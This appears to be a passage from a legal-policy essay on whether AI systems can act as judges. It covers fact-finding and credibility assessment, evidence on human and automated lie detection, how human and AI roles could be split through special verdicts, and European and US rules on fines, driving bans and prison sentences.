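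A court could therefore give the driver a fresh hearing whenever she asks and allow the city only a deferential appeal. This would also reduce the imbalance in the earlier calculation. If the city's appeals corrected only 40 per cent of the errors they challenged, 32 errors against the city would remain instead of about 10, compared with the 41 against drivers. But the gap would narrow partly because the court left more mistakes uncorrected, and getting more drivers to ask for a hearing would be a better way to close it. Between two private parties, such unequal rights would be hard to reconcile with equality of arms, which Deputat describes as a reasonable opportunity for each side to present its case without a substantial disadvantage.

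## Disputed facts

At the driver's hearing, the human judge has to work out what she was doing for eighteen minutes on a weekday afternoon. He has the warden's entry, the shopkeeper's note, three photographs and what the people involved tell him. Keeping this work for humans makes sense if they do it better than an AI system, or if there is another reason for a human to do it. The evidence that humans do it better is weaker than it might seem.

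### How a court finds a fact

A court first decides what evidence it may consider. It excludes irrelevant material and some relevant material, such as a confession the police obtained by threats. A judge sitting without a jury has often read such a confession before excluding it, and must then try to ignore it. A mixed court could avoid this by having someone else remove the excluded pages before the fact-finder opens the file.

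The court then decides how far to trust each witness. The shopkeeper may be lying to help a customer, or he may have mixed up two days. The court also has to draw inferences. Even if nobody saw the driver carry anything, a delivery slip for six boxes dated that day would make her account more likely.

The standard of proof sets how sure the court must be. In most civil cases, a party proves a fact by showing that it is more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts usually refuse to express as a number. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

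A simple formula shows why the standards differ. Let A be the harm of wrongly finding against a defendant, B the harm of wrongly finding in her favour, and p the probability that the claim against her is true. The court does less harm on average by finding against her only if

p > A / (A + B).

If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the threshold for conviction is a 50 per cent probability of guilt. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Better software could improve the estimate of the probability of guilt, but somebody still has to decide how bad each mistake is.

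Documents can settle some disputes even when the parties contradict each other. If a tenant says she paid her rent in May and the landlord denies it, the bank's records will normally show who is right. A warden's written entry about a disputed event does not settle it, because the entry is only his own account. A document settles a dispute if it records the fact in question and nobody has good reason to doubt who made it or when.

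Herbert Dixon Jr., a retired judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, predicts in ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* that AI judging will probably begin with brief, document-based proceedings, which would avoid questions of credibility. But documents can still raise those questions, as the driver's file shows. They may also settle fewer disputes in future, since generative AI makes it easy to fake a receipt or a photograph.

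### Why fact-finding might need a human

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that AI lacks the social skills needed for fact-finding, and that this is a difference in kind and not only in degree. While taking evidence, a judge questions a witness, understands each answer in the context of the case, and adjusts the next question. While assessing the evidence, the judge compares the testimony with her own experience of how people behave.

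Paar accepts that software can organise thousands of documents, point out possible inconsistencies and perhaps imitate the outward form of questioning. But she argues that a language model predicts words without understanding the world they describe. She adds that it has never felt fear or shame, so it can classify a frightened face without grasping what the fear means. In her view, more data and computing power would not give it this understanding.

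Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether language models understand anything. Even if Paar is right about this, her conclusion, like Zaradkiewicz's, holds only if a lack of understanding causes mistakes or if understanding matters in itself. The claim about mistakes can be at least partly tested.

Paar acknowledges that human judges often misread emotions. She adds that this makes a machine hard to evaluate, because nobody has a reliable record of what a witness really felt. But human judges are equally hard to evaluate without such a record, because we can't tell whether shared experience makes them accurate or only confident.

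Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, analysed 3,344 statements from eyewitness testimony. Witnesses spoke faster, more loudly and with fewer pauses when they remembered correctly. Listeners could use these cues to judge accuracy better than chance. This supports Paar, because a court that reads only a transcript loses some information. But listeners who didn't know the language also did better than chance, so this part of the skill doesn't depend on understanding the witness. That counts against Paar, because a computer can easily measure speed, volume and pauses.

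### How well people detect lies

The standard evidence on human lie detection is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people. Participants tried to distinguish lies from truths as they heard or watched them, without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

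People also seem to hold the wrong things against a speaker. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. An honest tenant who muddles her dates could therefore come across as a liar.

In most of these experiments, half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. The proportion of lies greatly affects how often an accusation of lying is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 witnesses lie. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, a judge would catch 47 of the liars and wrongly disbelieve 351 of the 900 honest witnesses, so only about 12 per cent of those disbelieved would have lied.

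A real judge should do better than this, because he doesn't have to rely on a stranger's manner. He can compare her story with the bank records, ask about details, and hear the other side question her. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people reached about 70 per cent accuracy with structured checklists or interview methods that make lying harder. Professional experience alone, for example as a police officer, made no significant difference. If human judges have an advantage, it probably comes from asking good questions, so a mixed court that sends a dispute to a human judge should give him time to ask them, which nine minutes with a file does not.

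### How often judges and juries agree

Nobody can check most verdicts against the truth, so researchers have compared how judges and juries decide the same case. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided criminal cases that juries were trying. Judge and jury agreed in 75 per cent of cases, according to the review article *Jury Research in America*.

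Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated part of the study with more than 300 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Before hearing the jury's verdict, judges wrote down the verdict they would have reached themselves. They agreed with the jury in just over 70 per cent of cases. In both studies, juries much more often acquitted defendants whom the judge would have convicted than convicted defendants whom the judge would have acquitted.

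Chance alone could produce much of the 75 per cent agreement between judge and jury. If each convicted 70 per cent of defendants at random, they would still agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If every case has one correct verdict, one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so with 75 per cent agreement their error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points, an average of at least 12.5 per cent each. The true figure could be higher, because they may also agree on the wrong verdict.

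The American Arbitration Association wants its AI arbitrator to match a human in 75 to 85 per cent of cases, which is no lower than the rate at which judges and juries match each other. The comparison is loose, since a verdict of guilty or not guilty is very different from a construction award, but it suggests that disagreement with one human is poor evidence that a machine is wrong.

Judges and juries may also disagree on a verdict even when they see the facts the same way. Eisenberg's team asked both judges and jurors how strong and complex the evidence was, and found that complexity explained little of their disagreement. Judges mostly seemed willing to convict on less evidence, although they acquitted more often than juries when they considered the prosecution's case weak. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) discusses Kalven and Zeisel's related idea that close evidence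 "liberates" jurors to follow values outside the law. In terms of the earlier formula, judges and juries may estimate p similarly but weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

### AI as a judge of credibility

Automated lie detection from text does better than unaided people, though not dramatically. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest review so far, combined results for 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4 per cent when half of the statements were lies, close to what people achieve with structured methods. Large language models scored 1.2 percentage points lower than older statistical models. But the researchers searched the literature in March 2025, so the review does not cover the newest models.

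The average also overstates how well the technology would work in court. About 42 per cent of the 289 reports in the review concerned fake reviews, and only 12 per cent used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a new set of data. In some earlier studies it fell to chance when the subject changed, so a system that can detect fake hotel reviews may be useless in a court dispute about something else.

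Even a system that correctly classified 74.4 per cent of both lies and truths would make many false accusations. Among the 1,000 witnesses in the earlier example, it would catch 74 liars and accuse 230 honest people, so about three-quarters of its accusations would be wrong. If a judge thought a witness was as likely to be lying as not, an accusation from the system would justify raising the probability of a lie to 74 per cent. That might be enough to decide a civil case, but it is well below a 91 per cent threshold.

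#### Direct comparisons

Studies that compare AI with people give very different results. In one that Loconte and colleagues described in 2025, lay people judging transcripts of interviews with unexpected questions were right 54.7 per cent of the time. Experts scored 59.4 per cent, and two machine-learning methods scored 69.4 and 77.3 per cent.

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found much worse performance by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in 12 studies with more than 19,000 simulated participants (Michigan State University, 2025). The model was most accurate, at 57.7 per cent, when judging people who described their feelings about friends. When it assessed interrogations about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the people cheats and liars. On interviews that humans judge with more than 70 per cent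 accuracy, it scored 15.9 per cent when the share of liars was realistic. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and a newer one might do far better, but courts should test for the tendency to believe people talking about friends and disbelieve suspects.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research in which AI was only slightly better than chance at detecting lies in hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 per cent accurate on real trials. The trial figure is hard to interpret because, as the 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues explains, researchers who use trial transcripts often infer who lied from the court's decision. If that happened here, the AI system was partly predicting whom courts believe, and it would be marked correct when it repeated a court's mistake.

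Good written reasons don't solve the problem of verification either. In a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that the quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its predicted outcome matched the court's. A driver who gets a clear, careful explanation of why the AI judge disbelieved her therefore has little reason to think the judge is more likely to be right. AI systems may also share human weaknesses such as sticking to first impressions, which the simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tended to do.

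#### A judge with a lie detector

A 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues suggests that a compromise in which an AI system assesses credibility and a human makes the decision may waste whatever accuracy the system has. The researchers showed 373 people statements about subjects such as a car accident or an operation, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI system. Half of the statements were lies. The verdicts were right 54 per cent of the time for some participants and 89 per cent of the time for others.

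Participants followed the more accurate system more often, but they departed from its verdict more when its confidence was very high, especially when it had classified the statement as a lie. Their involvement either reduced accuracy or made no difference. In an earlier experiment that the article cites, a system was 69 per cent accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

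This was partly because the participants overestimated their own ability to detect lies. They may also have been reluctant to call someone a liar based on an algorithm's prediction, and that reluctance might be good in a courtroom. Another study in the article found that people who chose to see an algorithm's prediction were more likely to follow it when it labeled a statement a lie than people who saw it automatically. A judge who asks a chatbot whether a witness is lying may therefore be especially likely to believe the answer.

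### If AI became the more accurate fact-finder

The arguments for humans would change if an AI system clearly did better at finding facts. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that many people would switch to cheaper AI judges if respected evaluators, working blind, found their results at least as good as human ones. Such evaluators can compare the quality of two judgments, but they can't tell from the judgments whether a tenant burned a carpet. A better test would use staged disputes. Volunteers could take part in a filmed event, and some could earn money by lying about it successfully. Human and AI judges could then hear the same testimony.

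If the AI system won such tests by a wide margin, Paar's argument would fail as a prediction about mistakes. Accuracy scores could not refute her other claim, that judging consists partly in how and why a judge reaches a decision. But that claim might not persuade a tenant who lost her deposit because a judge with plenty of life experience believed the wrong person.

The argument that a person who accuses someone of lying should be answerable for it would also still hold. The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), and four of the justices relied partly on a related argument, that assessing whether witnesses tell the truth is the jury's job. A better polygraph would not have answered that argument, because it was about who should decide.

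Humans would also still have to choose the standard of proof, but a legislature could do this once, in advance, for every case, so it is no reason to have a human at each hearing.

The most practical objection is that people could adapt to the machine. If every court used the same AI system, a landlord could test different versions of his story on a similar one until it rated him as truthful, which he can't do with a judge he has never met. The system's accuracy on honest volunteers and amateur liars would then be a poor guide to its accuracy in court.

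If an AI system had a large, well-tested advantage over human judges, these arguments would not justify a human hearing for everyone. They would support letting a party choose a human judge and constantly checking that litigants hadn't learned to manipulate the system. No AI system has such an advantage now, and a human judge remains the safer choice when the outcome depends on whom to believe.

### Dividing a case between humans and the AI judge

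A human can decide whom to believe without deciding the whole case. American federal courts already have a procedure for this, called a special verdict. Under Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can have the jury answer written questions of fact instead of deciding who should win. The judge then applies the law to the jury's answers. In a mixed court, the AI judge would apply the law instead.

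Under this procedure, the fact-finders do not have to learn the law. This matters especially for citizens. In a study by the psychologist and lawyer Shari Seidman Diamond, cited in the ABA Journal, jurors failed to understand their instructions in 17 per cent of cases. The AI judge is also easier to check, because once the facts are fixed, a party can see which rule it applied and redo the calculation.

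#### A dispute about a deposit

In a hypothetical case, a tenant moves out of a flat and her landlord keeps her whole $1,200 deposit. He claims $800 for a burned carpet, $350 for repainting walls she had painted blue, and $120 for returning the keys three days late.

The AI judge starts with the documents. A bank transfer confirms the deposit, and a receipt shows that the carpet was six years old. Under the invented rules of this court, a carpet lasts ten years and a landlord can claim only for the years that remain, so he can claim at most $320 for the burn (800 × 4/10). The painter's invoice and the rent of $40 a day support the other two sums. Even if the landlord wins every factual dispute, he can keep only $790, so the court can order him to return the other $410 before hearing any witnesses.

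Three disputes remain, and no document settles any of them:

| Question for the human judge | Deduction if yes | Deduction if no |
|---|---|---|
| Has the landlord proved that the burn appeared during the tenancy? | $320 | $0 |
| Has the tenant proved that he told her on the phone that the blue walls could stay? | $0 | $350 |
| Has the landlord proved that she returned the keys on 3 June and not on 31 May? | $120 | $0 |

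Each question includes the burden of proof. If the judge can't decide who is right about the keys, the answer is no and the landlord loses that point. Uncertainty about the phone call would count against the tenant.

After a 40-minute video hearing, the human judge answers yes, yes and no. He believes the tenant about the phone call because she remembers a joke about the colour that the landlord admits making. He doesn't believe the burn was already there, because she photographed every other defect when she moved in. The AI judge deducts $320 and orders a refund of $880, including the $410.

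There are only eight possible sets of answers, so the AI judge could show the parties all eight results before the hearing. A landlord who sees that the keys are worth at most $120 might drop that point, and the parties might settle the rest.

#### Questions that mix fact and law

Suppose the landlord also claims $150 for cleaning, and the law requires a tenant to leave the flat "reasonably clean". The human judge can find that the oven was greasy and the shelves were dusty, but deciding whether the flat was reasonably clean also requires applying a standard to those facts.

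If the AI judge applies the standard, it makes the kind of value judgment that Wolff would leave to humans. Breaking the question into smaller ones doesn't prevent this, because someone who asks the human only about the oven has already decided that the shelves don't matter.

American juries routinely answer such mixed questions, including whether a driver who caused an accident took reasonable care. A mixed court could likewise ask the human whether the flat was reasonably clean and briefly explain the legal test. The AI judge would still decide questions with a fixed answer, such as how to reduce the carpet's value for age.

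#### Who writes the questions

Whoever drafts the questions can influence the result. "How did the tenant burn the carpet?" assumes that the tenant burned it. "Did the landlord agree in writing to the blue walls?" makes the phone call irrelevant, even though the question sounds neutral.

A series of fair questions can also push people towards a conclusion. In *United States v. Spock* (1969), a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and three other opponents of the military draft, partly because the trial judge had given the jury ten special questions along with the general one about guilt. The court feared that jurors who answered step by step would feel bound to convict, even if they would have acquitted after considering the case as a whole.

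Asking jurors only for facts takes away some of their power to be lenient. If they report only when a tenant returned the keys, they can't decide that charging her three days' rent would be harsh because she was in hospital. The court could tell them what each answer would cost the tenant, but then they may choose the answer that produces the result they want. In a deposit dispute, it is probably better to keep the consequences out of the questions and let the law provide for hardship openly. The loss of leniency is a much stronger objection in a criminal case.

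Leaving a question out can matter more than wording it badly. Under Rule 49, if the judge omits a factual issue and a party doesn't demand it before the jury retires, that party loses the right to a jury on the issue, and the judge can decide it. In a mixed court, the same rule would let the AI judge decide a disputed fact because nobody noticed the omission. A tenant without a lawyer would be especially likely to miss it. A mixed court should therefore send any omitted factual issue back to the human judge or jury.

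An AI system could still write the first draft from the parties' statements. The parties should see the draft and be able to add questions, and a human judge should settle the final wording.

#### Answers that don't add up

Deciding each fact separately can also lead to the wrong result. Suppose a claim succeeds only if three independent facts are all true, and the human judge thinks each is 60 per cent likely. The judge answers yes to all three questions because each fact is more likely than not. But the chance that all three are true is about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An AI judge that mechanically applied the law to those answers would order payment even though the three facts are probably not all true.

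This problem doesn't arise in the deposit case because each question affects a separate deduction. When a claim depends on several facts all being true, the court could add a final question asking whether the claimant's whole account is more likely true than not. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this, since courts usually apply the standard of proof to each element of a claim separately.

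#### Whether the AI judge may override a finding

South Korea introduced jury trials in 2008, but its juries only advise the court. Under the law reproduced by the Library of Congress (2022), neither the jury's verdict nor its opinion on the sentence is binding. A judge who departs from the verdict has to explain why, according to The Blue Roof's *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders*. In June 2026, a Seoul court acquitted a bus driver over a passenger's death although four of the seven jurors had voted to convict, as Kim (2026) reports in *Bus Driver Acquitted in Jury Trial Over Passenger's Fatal Accident*.

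An AI judge should not have the same power. If it could reject the human's finding about the phone call, that finding would only be advice, and the AI would be making the decision. Requiring it to explain its decisions would restrain it very little, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for either result in seconds.

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution limits how federal courts can re-examine facts that a civil jury has decided. A judge can normally set aside a jury's finding only if no reasonable jury could have made it. In a mixed court, another human judge should apply that test.

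The AI judge could still help catch mistakes. If the human found that the tenant returned the keys on 31 May but also that she slept in the flat on 2 June, the AI could point out the apparent conflict and return both questions. American judges can also send a jury back to reconsider inconsistent answers. But an AI judge that kept returning an answer could wear the human down until he changed it. The AI should be able to return the questions only once, and should describe the conflict without suggesting which answer to change.

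## Penalties on people

Suppose the driver in the loading bay admits that she saw the sign and parked there for eighteen minutes with nothing to load. Nobody has to decide whom to believe, so the argument for a human fact-finder doesn't apply to her. If a human should still confirm her $60 fine, the reason has to be that the fine is a penalty.

### Who does the blaming

A car park that charges someone $60 and a city that fines them $60 take the same amount of money, but only the city tells them they did wrong. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that this condemnation separates punishment from other kinds of loss. He treated imprisonment as a clear example of punishment, but put parking tickets in a milder group with offside penalties in football, because they carry little condemnation.

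The earlier argument that a person should answer for calling the driver a liar therefore also applies to a prison sentence. A human judge can listen to a burglar, change her mind before sentencing him, and later explain why she thought three years was right.

One reply is that a judge expresses the public's condemnation, not her own, which is why she still convicts under a drugs law she thinks is foolish. Perhaps the public could express that condemnation through a machine instead. This reply works well for a fixed fine, because city councillors have already decided that blocking a loading bay is wrong and that it should cost $60, and voters can hold them to account for both decisions. It works badly for a burglar who faces anything up to ten years. The legislature has left open how severely to condemn him, so if an AI judge picks three years, no human has made that decision.

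### Judges who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, gives a reason to keep human judges even if machines become more accurate. It argues that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror who convicts a man of assault knows that she could one day be the defendant, which should make her take the decision seriously. Because jurors and defendants could trade places, citizens also govern each other as equals. An AI system does not meet the paper's condition, because nobody can put it on trial or send it to prison.

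In practice, the roles are often hard to reverse. Few judges run any real risk of prison, and no government can deport a juror who is a citizen, although it may deport the foreigner she convicts. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the judge only has to live under the same law, but it is unclear why a remote possibility of punishment would make her more careful. If the risk has to be real, their argument supports a jury of ordinary citizens much better than it supports a professional judge.

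The argument also gives little reason to require a human for every penalty. The councillors who set parking penalties park their own cars, so they can be penalised too. And a judge could never be in the position of a phone company facing a $50 million fine. The argument is most persuasive when one person decides how long another will spend in prison.

### Mercy and consistency

Mercy means punishing someone less than he deserves. It differs from allowing for an excuse, which reduces the blame he deserves. A driver who overstays her parking time because she is helping a man who has collapsed has an excuse, and the rules can list medical emergencies in advance. A thief whose daughter is dying may deserve the usual sentence, but a judge might still let him go home to her.

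No list of rules can cover every reason for mercy, so whoever decides the sentence needs discretion, but that doesn't prove the decision-maker must be human. A language model can read a letter about a dying daughter and recommend a lighter sentence, even if its designers never considered that situation. Sympathy for the defendant had no effect on GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's study, but a court could tell another model to take it into account.

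As with disputed facts, people could learn which stories persuade a single AI judge to show mercy. The court would then have to make that mercy a general rule or stop granting it.

Discretion also produces very different sentences for similar people. In the *Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 American federal judges to sentence the defendants in the same 20 case files. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

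These differences aren't always random. In 2023 the US Sentencing Commission reported that Black men received federal sentences 13.4 per cent longer than white men's, after controlling for factors such as criminal record and type of offence. The Commission's data omit some of what judges know, so bias may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who defends mercy has to accept that judges may show more of it to people who resemble them.

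An AI judge could make sentences consistent without making them fair. Suppose that three burglars each deserve 24 months. Three human judges give them 12, 24 and 36 months, while an AI judge gives each of them 30. A common measure of error squares each mistake and takes the average, which equals

bias² + variance.

The human judges have no bias on average, so their error equals their variance, which is 96. The AI judge has a bias of six months and no variance, so its error is only 36. But it has imposed 18 months of undeserved prison in total, compared with 12 from the human judges. Its mistake would also be harder to notice, because no burglar could point to another who got less. Nobody can observe the sentence a burglar deserves, so a court would have trouble measuring the bias. A model trained on past sentences could easily learn the 13.4 per cent gap and apply it consistently.

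Governments can also reduce disparity without AI. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, a law professor and economist, found in 2014 that disparities between judges had since doubled. The binding rules had evidently restrained judges, though they also left less room for mercy. A court could also show a judge the usual range of sentences before she decides and require reasons if she goes outside it. She would still decide how far to blame the offender and whether to show mercy.

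### What counts as a criminal charge in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention gives extra rights to anyone who faces a criminal charge, and a government can't take them away by calling the offence something else. In its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), the Strasbourg court sets out three tests, known as the Engel criteria after a 1976 case about the punishment of Dutch soldiers:

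1. how national law classifies the offence;
2. the nature of the offence;
3. how severe a penalty the person risks.

An offence counts as criminal if national law calls it criminal. Otherwise the judges look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, and either can be enough on its own. To assess the nature of the offence, they ask whether the rule applies to everyone or only to a group such as soldiers, whether it aims to punish or deter, and whether the penalty depends on a finding of guilt. To assess severity, they look at the maximum penalty the law allows. In the Engel case, several months in a disciplinary unit counted as criminal, but two days of strict arrest did not.

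Mr Öztürk's case shows how low the threshold is. The German authorities fined him 60 marks for careless driving after a collision. Germany had removed such offences from its criminal law, and it billed him for an interpreter, which a criminal defendant would have had for free. The European Court held that the offence was still criminal by nature, despite the small fine, because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. The driver's $60 fine would probably count as criminal too.

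However, calling a minor fine criminal doesn't give the driver a full criminal trial. *Öztürk* allows officials to impose the fine first if she can then take it to a proper tribunal (see the section on asking for a human). *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) relaxed the requirements for that tribunal. The Finnish authorities had added a surcharge of about €300 to a man's tax bill, and he wanted a hearing at which he could question the tax inspector. The Court accepted that this was a criminal charge but placed it outside the "hard core" of criminal law, and found that the Finnish courts could fairly decide the case on paper.

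In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) and *Findlay v. United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held that for serious charges the first tribunal must itself meet the requirements of Article 6, so a later appeal can't make up for a first trial that lacked independence or impartiality. A government therefore could not defend a prison sentence that an AI judge imposed in a contested case by offering a human hearing afterwards.

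### What an American jury has to decide

American law gives citizens a much larger part in punishment, but mostly in deciding the facts. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury in criminal cases, except for petty offences, normally those with a maximum prison term of six months or less.

The defendant in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) fired shots into a Black family's home and pleaded guilty to a firearms offence with a ten-year maximum. The judge decided that racial bias had motivated him and sentenced him to 12 years. The Supreme Court held that a jury must decide, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact other than a previous conviction that raises the maximum penalty.

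*Blakely v. Washington* (2004) explained what "maximum" means. Ralph Blakely had admitted kidnapping his wife, which allowed a sentence of up to 53 months under the state's standard range. The judge gave him 90 because he had acted with "deliberate cruelty", a fact that Blakely had not admitted and no jury had found. Let F be the facts that the defendant admitted or the jury found, and M(F) the highest sentence those facts allow. The judge may choose any sentence s as long as

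s ≤ M(F).

If another fact would raise M, a jury must decide it, unless the defendant admits it or gives up the right to a jury.

*Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) applied this rule to criminal fines. A gas company had stored mercury without a permit, and the law allowed a fine of $50,000 for each day. The judge counted 762 days, which made the maximum $38.1 million, but the jury hadn't decided how long the offence lasted. In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), a man faced at least 15 years in prison, instead of at most ten, if he had committed his past burglaries on separate occasions. The Court held that a jury must also decide whether the occasions were separate. A clerk or an AI system can look up a conviction in a register, but deciding whether several burglaries were one episode takes judgment.

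None of these cases requires a jury to choose the sentence. If a burglar admits every relevant fact, a judge may choose a sentence between zero and M without a jury ever being involved. The *Apprendi* rule governs only the maximum and doesn't protect the choice of a sentence below it, where the arguments about blame and mercy are strongest. Other parts of the law fill some of this gap. For example, Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to judges who normally serve for life, so Congress could hardly let an AI judge sentence people for federal crimes.

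#### Civil penalties

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases involving more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, could not use in-house judges to impose penalties for fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the most important factor was the remedy, because a civil penalty punishes wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone lost. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which includes immigration, tax collection and public benefits.

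The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) has since shown how an agency can issue penalties without a jury. The Commission believed that AT&T and Verizon had failed to protect their customers' location data. It sent each company a notice, considered its written reply, and ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million.

A company that receives such an order can pay and appeal to judges who sit without a jury and review the existing record. If it does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and the company can then have a jury decide the whole case from the beginning. Until the company pays or loses in court, the Commission can't seize its property, charge interest or use the order against it. The justices upheld this procedure by eight votes to one because the order doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

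A legislature could put an AI judge in the Commission's place. The AI's order would then bind nobody until a human jury had the chance to decide. A penal order becomes final if the accused does not respond, but under this model the government would have to sue or give up. No government would sue thousands of drivers for $60 each, so the model suits large fines.

In its ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on older cases in which an official's findings went to the later jury as *prima facie* evidence, which proves a point unless the other side rebuts it. The Commission's findings don't have this effect, but the older cases suggest that Congress could give it to an AI judge's findings. Jurors might then defer to the AI judge, making their decision less independent than it looked. It would be safer not to tell them what the AI judge had decided.

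The companies also misunderstood their position. They paid, and argued in court that the orders were mandatory because the statute says the Commission "imposes" penalties. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment, but according to the Congressional Research Service he would have returned the money because the companies had paid in good faith. If two telephone companies with expensive lawyers thought they had to pay, a driver who receives a similar letter will think so too.

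The Congressional Research Service also thinks the ruling gives some support to a simpler scheme, in which the accused chooses between the agency and a federal court with a jury. Choosing the agency would mean giving up the jury. Congress might similarly let a company choose a quick decision from an AI judge instead of a jury trial.

### Four sanctions under both sets of rules

The European column in this table is based on the assumption that only humans can form a tribunal under Article 6. The European Court has not decided whether that is true. The American column covers only what the federal constitution requires, and some states give people wider rights to a jury.

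| Sanction | European Convention | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parking fine | A human tribunal, if the driver asks, often on paper | Notice and a chance to be heard by someone neutral, but no jury |
| Large regulatory fine on a company | A court that can reconsider the facts and the law, if the company asks | For most federal penalties, a jury before the fine becomes binding, if the company wants one |
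| Driving ban | A human court, before or after the ban starts | A hearing, sometimes only afterwards, and usually no jury |
| Prison term | A human court from the start | A jury for guilt if the maximum exceeds six months, and a judge for the sentence |

#### The parking fine

Neither system requires a human to approve the driver's $60 fine if she accepts it. An AI judge can therefore confirm parking fines as well as cancel them, as long as a human will decide the case again on request.

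In America the first decision-maker must also be neutral. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), an Ohio mayor tried traffic cases in a village that depended heavily on the fines. The Supreme Court held that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge from the start, even though he could have a new trial later. Four years later, in *North v. Russell*, the Court let a judge with no legal training jail a drink-driver for 30 days, because the driver could have a new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. A later human hearing may therefore make up for an AI judge's lack of legal skill, but probably not for the city's finance department controlling the AI's settings.

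#### The company's fine

European countries allow regulators to impose very large fines before a court hears the case. In *A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the Court accepted a €6 million competition fine because the company could challenge it before judges with power to review every question of fact and law. An AI judge could in principle replace the regulator at the first stage. American law is stricter for most federal penalties, because the company can insist on a jury before it has to pay. Vos, speaking in Sydney about the Australian constitution, found it hard to imagine that a machine could ever properly be a jury. The same is surely true in America, so the right to a jury guarantees a human more clearly than the right to a tribunal does.

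The odd result is that a phone company facing a $57 million fine has a federal right to a jury, while a driver facing a $60 fine does not. The moral arguments favor the driver, since a company has no life to ruin and hardly needs mercy. The difference is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a mistake about $57 million can make thousands of people lose their jobs or savings.

#### The driving ban

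The European Court treats driving bans and penalty points for traffic offences as criminal penalties. The *Malige judgment of 23 September 1998* concerned a French driver who exceeded the speed limit by more than 30 kilometres an hour. He refused to pay the fine, chose to stand trial and argued that the speed reading was unreliable. French law took points from his licence automatically once the court had convicted him, and the European Court accepted this because he had already been able to contest the offence before judges. An AI system could therefore subtract the points, provided a human court was available to decide whether the driver was speeding.

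The American position is similar. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a lorry driver's licence under a formula based on his traffic convictions and offered a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure. It noted that he didn't seriously dispute his record and only wanted to ask for leniency. The justices thought meeting an official might make him feel he had received more personal attention, but wouldn't protect any legal right.

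Both systems should therefore require more than they do. If a lorry driver loses his job because of a ban, a successful appeal can't fully undo the harm. Unless he is an immediate danger on the road, the ban should start only after he has had the chance to see a human judge.

#### The prison term

Both systems require a human to make the decision to imprison someone. In the United States, a jury decides guilt in serious cases and a judge chooses the sentence. It is unsettled whether a defendant can agree to let AI decide instead. The European Court of Human Rights has let defendants give up some rights in return for a shorter procedure, if they did so voluntarily and with full knowledge. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) asks whether people should be able to consent to a machine's decision in criminal cases as well as civil ones.

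Defendants shouldn't be able to waive their right to a human judge or jury when prison is at stake. A man in custody who can have an AI judge today or a human one in eight months isn't choosing freely. The public also has an interest in who sends people to prison, and a defendant can't waive that interest on the public's behalf.

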